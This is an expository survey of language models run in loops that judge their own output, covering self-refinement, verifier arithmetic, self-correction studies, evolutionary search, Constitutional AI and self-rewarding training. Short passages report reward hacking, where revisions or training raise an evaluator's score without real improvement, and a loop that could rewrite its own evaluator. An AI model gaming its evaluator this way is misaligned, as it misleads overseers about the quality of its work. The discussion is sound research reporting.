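# Language models in loops that evaluate their own output, and the open-ended systems built on them

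## From a single answer to a loop

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and extends it a few characters at a time. Its output depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In the simplest use, the user asks a question and the model answers it once. Any mistake in the answer remains unless the user notices it.

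The same model can also sit inside a loop. It writes a candidate answer, something scores the candidate, a short program keeps or discards it, and the next prompt includes part of what has happened so far. Researchers use these loops to polish prose, train models on their own best output, search for algorithms and draft whole research papers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers on the subject from 2024 onwards. Of these, 74% date from 2026, a striking share even for a sample that leans towards recent work.

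Such a loop has five parts. The generator is the language model, with its prompt, that produces candidates. The evaluator scores each candidate, and can be another call to a language model, a set of software tests, a simulator, or a person. The selection rule determines which candidates to keep based on their scores. The memory stores the kept candidates, and sometimes notes on the failures, so that later prompts can use them. The stopping rule determines when the process ends. Without the memory, the system is a filter that generates many answers and keeps the best, and if the evaluator is removed too, it just produces a single answer.

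### The loop in symbols

Mhapsekar, Contreras and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, write the loop down compactly. Their problem came from computer hardware. When a processor's cache, its small fast store of recently used data, is full, a replacement policy chooses which item to throw out. They had language models write such policies as C++ code and had a simulator measure how well each one worked. Slightly simplified, round t of their loop has three steps:

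1. xₜ ∼ p( · | π(Mₜ))
2. rₜ = r(xₜ)
3. Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, rₜ)

Mₜ is the memory at the start of round t. The function π turns that memory into a prompt, for instance by pasting in the best program so far with a request to improve it. The generator p is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible output given the prompt. The sign ∼ means that the candidate xₜ is a random draw from those probabilities. The evaluator r maps the candidate to a score rₜ, which here comes from the simulator's measurements. The update rule U takes the old memory, the candidate and its score, and returns the memory for the next round.

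The notation splits the selection rule between U, which determines what enters the memory, and π, which determines what the next prompt shows. In one version that Mhapsekar and colleagues tried, the memory held every working program and π put the five highest scorers in the prompt. In another, the memory held no programs and up to 32 short notes on what had helped, what had failed and what remained open. The stopping rule is the value of t at which the loop ends, which was 50 in their main comparison. The generator p has no subscript t because its weights are the same in every round, so the loop can improve only through what the memory adds to the prompt.

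A score does not have to be a number. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one of the first loops of this kind, a single model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and then rewrites the draft using that feedback. Here rₜ is the written feedback, and the memory is the draft together with that feedback. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes ending this loop either after a preset number of rounds or when the draft's quality stops changing.

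### Why checking can be easier than writing

*Self-Refine* uses the same model to write and to judge, with no information from outside. The usual explanation for how the output could still improve is that recognising a good output can be easier than producing one. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives Sudoku as an example. Filling in the grid means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid is trivial. Similarly, a team of engineers may need years to write the software for a large website, but any visitor can tell whether the site works.

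Many tasks lack this asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. In an extreme case from computer science, anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Wei also points out that preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests can make tedious checking quick.

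*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers the same intuition for language models, that a writer has to find a good text among a vast number of possible texts, while a judge only has to assess the one at hand. A model also writes in order and cannot take back an early word, but when it judges, it has the whole text in its prompt. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for how much a model's outputs improve when its own judgements are used to filter or reweight them.

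Whether that gap is large enough to be useful depends on the task and the model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check solutions on nine benchmarks. Checking helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and less on questions of fact, where verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Models that checked their own answers gained least, and the strongest model families gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already checked their work while solving the problems. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

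*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports a related asymmetry. Training a model to solve problems better did not improve its judgment of its own solutions by a similar amount, but training it to judge them did improve its solving. A model's skill at solving problems is therefore a poor guide to how well it can judge its own solutions.

### The arithmetic of filtering

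How much a judge helps comes down to three rates. Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. For 1,000 answers that gives:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| All answers | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

Of the 410 accepted answers, 270 are right, or 66%, so the filter has more than doubled the accuracy without any change to the generator. Lu and colleagues call the difference, here 36 percentage points, verifier gain. If the judge accepted 90% of the wrong answers too, it would pass 270 right answers and 630 wrong ones, and the accuracy among them would be 30% again. Any judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often produces no verifier gain, however strict it is.

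The share of accepted answers that are right depends on how often the generator is right and on the ratio of the judge's two acceptance rates. The judge in the table is 4.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4.5, from 3:7 to 27:14, or 66%. Reducing false acceptances would improve this share most. A judge that accepted every right answer would raise it only to 68%, while one that accepted 5% of wrong answers instead of 20% would raise it to 89%. On harder problems, where the generator is right 5% of the time, only 19% of the answers the original judge accepts are right.

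Drawing more samples does not get round this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a right answer when one draws N samples and submits a random one of those that the judge accepts:

S(N) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that a sample is right and also passes the judge, 0.27 in the example, and s is the chance that a sample passes at all, 0.41. The second factor is the chance that at least one of the N samples passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, while a/s stays fixed. The chance of success is therefore 43% with two samples, 61% with five and just under 66% with ten, and more samples barely raise it. With ten samples, the chance that at least one is right is 97%, but the judge cannot reliably pick out a right answer.

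Asking the judge a second time would multiply the odds by 4.5 again and bring the accuracy to 90% if the second verdict were independent of the first. But real judges tend to repeat their mistakes, and different judges often make the same ones. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were each accepted as correct by at least six of eight model judges.

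In the plain filter described above, a wrong acceptance results in one wrong answer. In a loop with memory, the accepted answer goes into the next prompt or the next round of training. With the judge in the table, about a third of the answers that enter the memory are wrong, and the generator then uses them to produce later answers.

### Judges and external evaluators

The source of the verdict therefore matters a good deal. From here on, a "judge" is an evaluator that is itself a language model, often the same one that wrote the candidate. An external evaluator reaches its verdict without a language model, by running code against tests, comparing an answer with a known solution, checking a formal proof or taking a measurement from a simulator.

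*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how well repeated sampling works with and without such a check. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issue reports from open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt passed the software's own tests for 56% of the issues. The same tests both selected the winning attempt and graded it, so 56% is a best-case result for an external evaluator.

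MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, had no comparable check. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. To choose among the samples, Brown and colleagues tried majority votes and reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, but the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, a practical example of the ceiling calculated above.

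External evaluators have their own weaknesses. Tests let some faulty programs through, and they exist only for tasks that somebody has made checkable; no test suite can measure whether a story is moving. Evaluation is also only partly external when a model writes the tests for its own code, because the model sets the standard even though a computer runs the tests. Even so, Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of itself at the bottom, and they observe that reported self-improvement is stronger in systems that use higher-ranked signals.

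### What a loop can change

Loops with the same evaluator can do very different things, depending on what they change. Those that change the least revise only the answer, and nothing carries over to the next question.

Other loops change what engineers call the harness or scaffolding, which consists of the model's standing prompt, its stored notes, and the code that calls it and gives it tools. People can read these changes, which last as long as someone keeps the files.

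Still others alter the weights by training the model on outputs that the evaluator approved. Such a change can affect everything the model does afterwards, and nobody can inspect it simply by reading. *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides updates mainly into those made to the weights and those made to the context, the text that the model receives. Chen and colleagues add the possibility of a loop that rewrites its own evaluator, which would leave no fixed standard for judging whether the system has improved.

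### Evolutionary search and archives

Many of these loops take their design from evolutionary search, a family of optimisation methods dating from the 1960s. An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidate solutions and gives each a score, called its fitness. It picks parents, favouring high scorers, and makes altered copies of them, called mutations. Sometimes it also combines parts of two parents, which is called crossover. The offspring replace weaker members of the population, and the cycle repeats. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains that such methods need only the score, not a formula for how it depends on the candidate, so they work even when the score comes from a complicated simulation. Classical mutation is random, which works for a list of numbers but ruins most programs and paragraphs. A language model can take a program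 or paragraph in its prompt and write a sensible variant. It can also do crossover. Mhapsekar and colleagues asked a model for cache policies that combined the mechanisms of two parents. When they removed that step, the average share of requests the cache could serve fell by 21.8 percentage points, from 47.9%, on workloads not used in the search.

An archive stores earlier candidates from which a search draws its next starting points. Without one, a search that starts only from the best candidate so far gets stuck when every small change to that candidate makes it worse, even if a quite different solution would be better. Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, is widely used to prevent this. The user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their ranges into cells. Each cell holds the fastest robot found so far of that height and weight. In each round, the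 program picks a robot from a random cell, makes a mutated copy and measures it. The new robot goes into the cell that matches its own height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A mediocre tall robot therefore stays in the archive until a faster tall robot replaces it, and meanwhile its descendants may do well in a distant cell. Search that keeps the best candidate of each kind, rather than only the best overall, is called quality-diversity search.

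Variety matters for another reason when a language model writes the mutations. Mhapsekar and colleagues describe an imitation cycle in which the prompt shows the model its highest-scoring programs, the model writes close variants of them, the archive stores the variants, and the next prompt is more uniform than the last. In their adaptations of earlier search methods, new code came to resemble well-known cache policies, with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. They tested their own reimplementations on a single hardware problem, so the figures are weak evidence about the original systems, but the same cycle could arise in any loop that shows a model its past successes.

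### From prompts to loops

Language models went from single prompts to loops between 2020 and 2023. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, established the single prompt, which gave the model an instruction and anywhere from zero to about a hundred examples, without changing its weights. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced examples that spell out their reasoning, so that the model also reasons before it answers. Eight such examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In a control experiment, putting the reasoning after the answer barely changed accuracy, so the benefit seems to depend on the model having its own intermediate text to work from. Two months later, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of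 Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and took the most common final answer, which raised the same model's score on the same test from 56.5% to 74.4%. This method used agreement among the samples to evaluate answers, but it fed nothing back into a later prompt. *Self-Refine* added that feedback in March 2023, and by 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve was using a version of the loop to discover new algorithms.

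Researchers have since built the loop into at least eight kinds of system: models that criticise and rewrite their own answers, models that train on outputs they have judged themselves, prompts that evolve, archives of varied programs and writing, generators of training environments for other learners, searches for programs that score well on a test, agents that rewrite their own code, and pipelines that write and review research papers. Some of the builders hope for open-endedness as well as better answers. The abstract of *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes open-endedness as an unending supply of things that are new yet learnable.

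## A model that criticises and rewrites its own answer

*Self-Refine*, described in the previous section, is about the simplest loop that can improve an output. It needs only one model and three prompts, one for a draft, one for feedback specific enough to act on, and one for a rewrite. The loop can end when the feedback contains nothing left to fix. The basic method has no real selection rule, because each new draft replaces the old one whether or not it is better.

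In 2023 Aman Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks: replying in a dialogue, speeding up code, making code more readable, solving mathematics problems, reversing the sentiment of a review, inventing acronyms, and writing text that contains a given list of words. They reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over the first drafts of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, except in mathematics, where there was almost no gain.

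Reflexion, from the same year, runs the loop across several attempts at one task. As *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) describes it, an agent that fails writes and stores a reflection on the failure, then adjusts its behaviour on the next attempt. The agent therefore needs a way to detect failure, and the main dispute about the early results was over where that information came from.

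### With and without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that Reflexion and a similar method had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only when its answer was wrong. They repeated such experiments using the correct answers and then without them, so that the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. They called the second condition intrinsic self-correction, meaning that a model revises its answer without outside information. In each round, the model reviewed its previous answer and tried again, for at most two rounds.

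| Accuracy (%) | First answer | With answer key | Without key, round 1 | Without key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

GSM8K is the set of grade-school word problems from the previous section, and CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The GPT-4 rows cover only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4's drop on GSM8K is 13 fewer correct answers.

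With the answer key, accuracy cannot go down, since the loop never changes a right answer. It would go up even if the model learned nothing from its own feedback. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. A program that replaced GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random guesses among the untried options would fix a quarter of them in the first round and half by the second, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 with its written critiques reached 89.7%.

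Without the answer key, the model has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and these models did that badly. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake. On CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are often loosely relevant to the question, asking the model to look for problems seems to have pushed it towards another option. The wording of the prompt affected the results, but Huang and colleagues found no wording that improved them. With the mildest of three review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%.

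Later work mostly attributes the difficulty to finding errors rather than fixing them. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* summarises experiments in which models could rarely locate the step where their own reasoning went wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, adds that more careful checking doesn't help when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, because the critic has the same gap.

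Huang and colleagues also raised an objection that applies well beyond their own experiments. Criticism and rewriting take extra calls to the model, which could be used for a simpler method instead. The team tested a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a GSM8K problem, read one another's answers and revise. After two rounds of this debate, which used nine responses in all, accuracy was 83.0%. A majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

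The other objection is that the first prompt in *Self-Refine*'s word-list task did not make the full task clear. The model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, and self-feedback raised the share of words it included from 44% to 67%. But only the feedback step made it clear that every word had to appear. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, a newer version of GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and the self-correction loop then lowered this to 75.1%.

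Their conclusion applies only to reasoning. They accept that self-correction can make a response safer or change its style, because models are much better at judging whether a response is inappropriate than whether a derivation is sound.

### Newer models and easier checks

Those experiments used models from 2023. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran five newer models through a single round of self-correction. They chose tasks where they thought a second look might help, with Boolean satisfiability (SAT) as the clearest case. A SAT problem gives a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x15 is true or x19 is false", and the solver must set every variable so that all the clauses hold. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list of clauses.

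All five models improved on SAT, with Claude Haiku 4.5 rising from 75.64% to 93.59% and Mistral Large from 34.62% to 64.96%. In the other six rows, 14 of the 30 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, and the score fell in four. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.34% to 46.99% on the short-answer part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large both lost about a point on its multiple-choice part.

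The clearest drop in score came in Codenames, a word game. The model sees six words and must give a one-word clue that leads a partner to three of them and away from the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889 because its second clues were on average worse than its first. Frequent rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and its score rose.

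Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it is to verify an answer to each of 23 kinds of puzzle in BBEH. Gains tended to be larger on puzzles whose answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) and on those that demanded more reasoning (0.54). Scores rose by an average of 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, but fell by 4.3 on film recommendations.

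Both of Huang's objections still partly apply here. On BBEH, the first prompt told the model to act as a precise short-answer engine, and only the revision prompt said that it could think step by step. Chain-of-thought experiments showed in 2022 that room to reason improves accuracy on its own, so some of the BBEH gain may have nothing to do with self-correction. Nobody compared the extra calls with a majority vote, either. The SAT result is harder to attribute to other causes, but it is less useful than it looks because a few lines of code can check a SAT solution faster and without error.

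### Counting repairs and damage

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 18 points on SAT and lost half a point on multiple-choice BBEH. A simple accounting rule explains how the same procedure can do both. Suppose a model answers N questions and then revises all its answers. Questions that stay right, or stay wrong, cannot affect the difference between the two scores. Each wrong answer that becomes right adds one to the total, and each right answer that becomes wrong takes one away, so

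change in accuracy = (wrong-to-right − right-to-wrong) / N

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures in Stav and colleagues work out as follows, in percent of all questions:

| | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 6.4 | +17.9 |
| BBEH multiple choice | 21.75 | 13.25 | 12.75 | 52.25 | −0.5 |

On SAT the model corrected 42 of its 57 wrong answers and made none of the right ones wrong. On BBEH it corrected 51 answers out of 400 but made 53 right ones wrong, so its accuracy barely changed even though 104 answers had switched between right and wrong.

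Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, rewrites the rule in terms of two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a is the accuracy of the first answers,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

Revision therefore helps only if the recovery rate divided by the harm rate is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy before revision. At 50% accuracy, the recovery rate only has to exceed the harm rate, but at 90% it must be more than nine times as high.

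Self-correction looks good on weak models because they have few right answers to lose. In Zhang's data, Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. It corrected 381 of its wrong answers (35%) and changed 44 of its right answers (19%) to wrong ones. A model with the same two rates that began at 90% would lose almost 14 points. In the experiment by Stav and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 spoiled 63% of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but its score still rose from 13.5% to 20%.

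Phi-4-reasoning-plus illustrates the other end. It solved 1,220 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems at first. Revision repaired 27% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 2.5% of its right ones, a ratio of more than ten to one, and it still finished four answers down. (The set-up cut off about half of its reasoning at a length limit, so it might do better with more room.)

Zhang found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 pairings of an open model with a test. The run records are incomplete and the procedure differed between models, so the individual results are more trustworthy as examples than as a ranking.

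One remedy is to revise only some of the answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict whether a revision would help, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But on a test of causal reasoning, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder blocked all revision, which would have raised the score by almost 28 points. A cautious prompt can also prevent useful changes. OLMo-3-7B had to output KEEP or CHANGE after checking each GSM8K answer, with KEEP as the default, and it got the same 533 problems right before and after the check.

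### Checking inside a single answer

Since these methods appeared, models have come to do much of the checking within the answer itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this developed in one family of models. The developers gave a model mathematics, coding and logic problems without telling it how to reason, and sampled 16 attempts at each. A program checked every final answer against the known solution, or ran the code against tests. The reward weighted correctness and use of the required format equally. Training then made attempts that scored above the average for their problem more likely, and the others less likely.

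During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to verify steps, go back and try other approaches. In one example, it was rearranging an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "wait", returned to the original equation and started again. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answer key is legitimate here because it is used only in training. When a user asks a new question, there is no answer key, so the model's checks are again intrinsic self-correction.

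Those checks contribute less than the text suggests, according to Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *First Try Matters*. They had a language model mark each place in the reasoning of eight models where a candidate answer appeared, and counted everything after the first candidate as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved the first candidate. In one 7B model (7 billion weights), it raised the accuracy of the first candidate by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.1 points.

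Continuing past the first candidate answer still improves accuracy somewhat. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after its first candidate, its output was 30% shorter and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Their definition also leaves out any checking before the first candidate. If a model corrects a mistake halfway through a derivation, the improvement counts towards the first candidate's accuracy, which may well be what happened in the square-root example.

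d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at changes of strategy in the middle of an answer, using small models that they trained with reinforcement learning themselves. Such changes occurred in about 6% of answers and usually went with lower accuracy. This could just mean that models change course on hard problems. However, when the two researchers compared answers to the same mathematics problem, those with a change of course were still about 8 points less likely to be right. A model may also change course because the attempt is already going badly, so the comparison does not prove that the change did the damage. It does count against the idea that a sudden "wait" usually marks an insight.

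Some models write several complete solutions before they commit to one. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared the first solution with the later ones for five open reasoning models on two hard tests. Excluding cases where both were right, the later solutions replaced a right first solution with a wrong one in 13% to 21% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 1% to 7%. *First Try Matters* found a small net gain instead, perhaps because a model can write a bad second solution and still submit the first. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues inserted a message into the reasoning saying that it contained an error. Qwen3-8B corrected the error 67% of the time when it was still working on its first solution. Once it had moved on to later solutions, it mostly changed the wording and kept the same faulty logic. So models can often fix a mistake when something points it out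 early, which fits the view that finding mistakes is harder than fixing them.

Training might make models better at correcting their own answers, though the evidence conflicts. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training examples in which reflection corrected a wrong answer, from none to all, but the trained models became no better at correcting their own wrong answers. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports more success with a two-stage method that first trains a model on its own critiques, filtered using known answers, and then rewards effective reflection. The smallest models in that study, with 1.5 billion weights, gained little.

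### What remains for a separate critique step

If a model has already checked its work, a second check has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. The strongest model in the experiments by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gained 1.4 points on the short-answer part of BBEH and a statistically insignificant 1.1 points on the multiple-choice part, though it rose from 97% to 100% on SAT. Smaller reasoning models sometimes gained more. In Zhang's data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved by 6.5 points on GSM8K, correcting 130 wrong answers and spoiling 44 right ones.

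A prompted second pass can raise accuracy even if the model has little skill at judging answers. In an experiment by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, a 1.5B model answered mathematics problems, then answered them again with an added line telling it to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Over 320,000 attempts, the second pass corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and spoiled about 23,500 right ones, so the recovery rate and the harm rate were both 23%. Accuracy rose because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a second pass would lower the accuracy of any model that started above 50%.

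In long, multi-step tasks, models prompted to reflect can do so only as a formality. *ReFlect* (2026) examined runs in which models had to pause and check their state, assumptions and direction. Reflection changed the approach in one of 60 runs with a Qwen model and in none of 60 with a Llama model, and the one change replaced one wrong answer with another. Most of the reflections were stock phrases saying that everything was on track.

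A separate critique step is easier to justify when it adds something the first pass lacked. Huang and colleagues point to error messages from running the code, search results and calculators, which give the model information it could not get by rereading its own work. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* also cites work in which a separately trained critic improved reasoning more than self-generated feedback did. For tone, safety or house style, the model may judge its own draft well enough for a critique step to help, provided the first prompt stated the requirements and the draft still falls short.

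In any of these uses, the loop needs a rule for rejecting a revision, which *Self-Refine* lacks in its basic form. If a test exists, the loop can keep the version that passes. If the model is the only evaluator, a single round may spoil a few good answers. Many rounds with the same evaluator also risk reward hacking, in which revisions raise the evaluator's rating of the draft without making it better at the task.

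## A model trained on its own judgements

Unlike *Self-Refine*, some loops train the model on the answers its judge preferred. The generator p from the first section then becomes pₜ, a slightly different model in each round. Any improvement should appear in the model's first answer to a new question, without extra calls. But if the judge approves a bad answer and the model trains on it, similar answers become more likely. When one model is both generator and judge, training also changes the judge and may make it worse.

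### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this kind of training at the AI company Anthropic to make a chat assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it would often help with harmful requests too. Their constitution was a list of 16 short principles, which they chose fairly informally. In the first stage, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers:

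1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke something harmful, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app for the job.
2. A second prompt, based on a randomly chosen principle, asks how the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. A third prompt asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The model now advises against the hacking.
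4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with newly drawn principles until there are four revisions.
5. A pretrained model, which has so far only learned to continue text, trains on the original prompts paired with the revised answers.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of them written by a model, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the assistant useful. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, asking directly for a rewrite without a critique worked almost as well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the instruction to remove harmful content, which the model learns to follow by default.

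The second stage replaces human comparisons of harmfulness with a model's. The assistant from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model chooses the less harmful one according to one of the principles. Its probabilities for the two answers, say 0.7 and 0.3, become the training label. These labels, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, train a preference model, a network that gives any answer a score. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. When Bai and colleagues let the feedback model reason before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and the assistant's answers became more extreme, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

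Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never gave evasive replies. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because Bai and colleagues had told these workers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels had tended to reward evasion. Too much training led to reward hacking, in which the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

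### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The preference model in Constitutional AI stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so it cannot improve along with the assistant. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave both jobs to one model, Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 sample evaluations. A model had written the evaluations, and the team kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. The result was M1, the starting point for a loop with five steps:

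1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the human ones. (In a side experiment, the model being trained wrote them itself.)
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does so three times, and the loop averages the scores.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
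5. The model trains on these pairs and becomes the next generator and judge.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed reference model, normally a copy from before the round. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the ratio π/π₀ rises for the preferred answer compared with the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues found that training on pairs helped but training on good answers alone did not.

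They ran the loop twice, with 3,964 pairs to produce M2 and 6,942 to produce M3.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length, relative to M1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers. The evaluator was GPT-4, and language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so some of the gain may be due to length. The researchers themselves also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. Before the loop began, training on 1,630 evaluations checked against human rankings had raised the model's agreement with those rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The loop added three more points without any new examples of judging.

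*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the model to judge. The model compares two of its own evaluations of the same answer and picks the better one, and it is then trained on these choices. To stop answers from getting longer, the loop uses the shortest of the near-best answers as the preferred one and the longest of the near-worst as the rejected one. Over four rounds, with GPT-4 again as the evaluator, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Plain self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about 4 of the 16.5 points.

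These gains were mostly in conversation and following general instructions. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the earlier methods do poorly in mathematics, and introduces a version in which the model judges individual reasoning steps.

### Measuring the generation-verification gap

A higher win rate after training may come from good judgement, but also from longer answers or better formatting. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, isolated the judge's contribution by measuring it before any training takes place. For a generator f and a judge g, they define

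gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

J(f) is the expected quality of the generator's answers, which for mathematics is the share that are right. f[w] is the same generator with each answer's probability multiplied by a weight w, which depends on the judge's score for that answer, and the results rescaled to sum to 1. In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest, which makes f[w] a filter. The judge in the first section raised accuracy from 30% to 66%, a gap of 36 percentage points.

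Training on the filtered answers should then raise accuracy by at least the gap, minus whatever the model fails to learn from them. A strong generator has little room to improve, so Song and colleagues also compute a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score. If every question had the rates in that example, the relative gap would be 36/70, or 51%.

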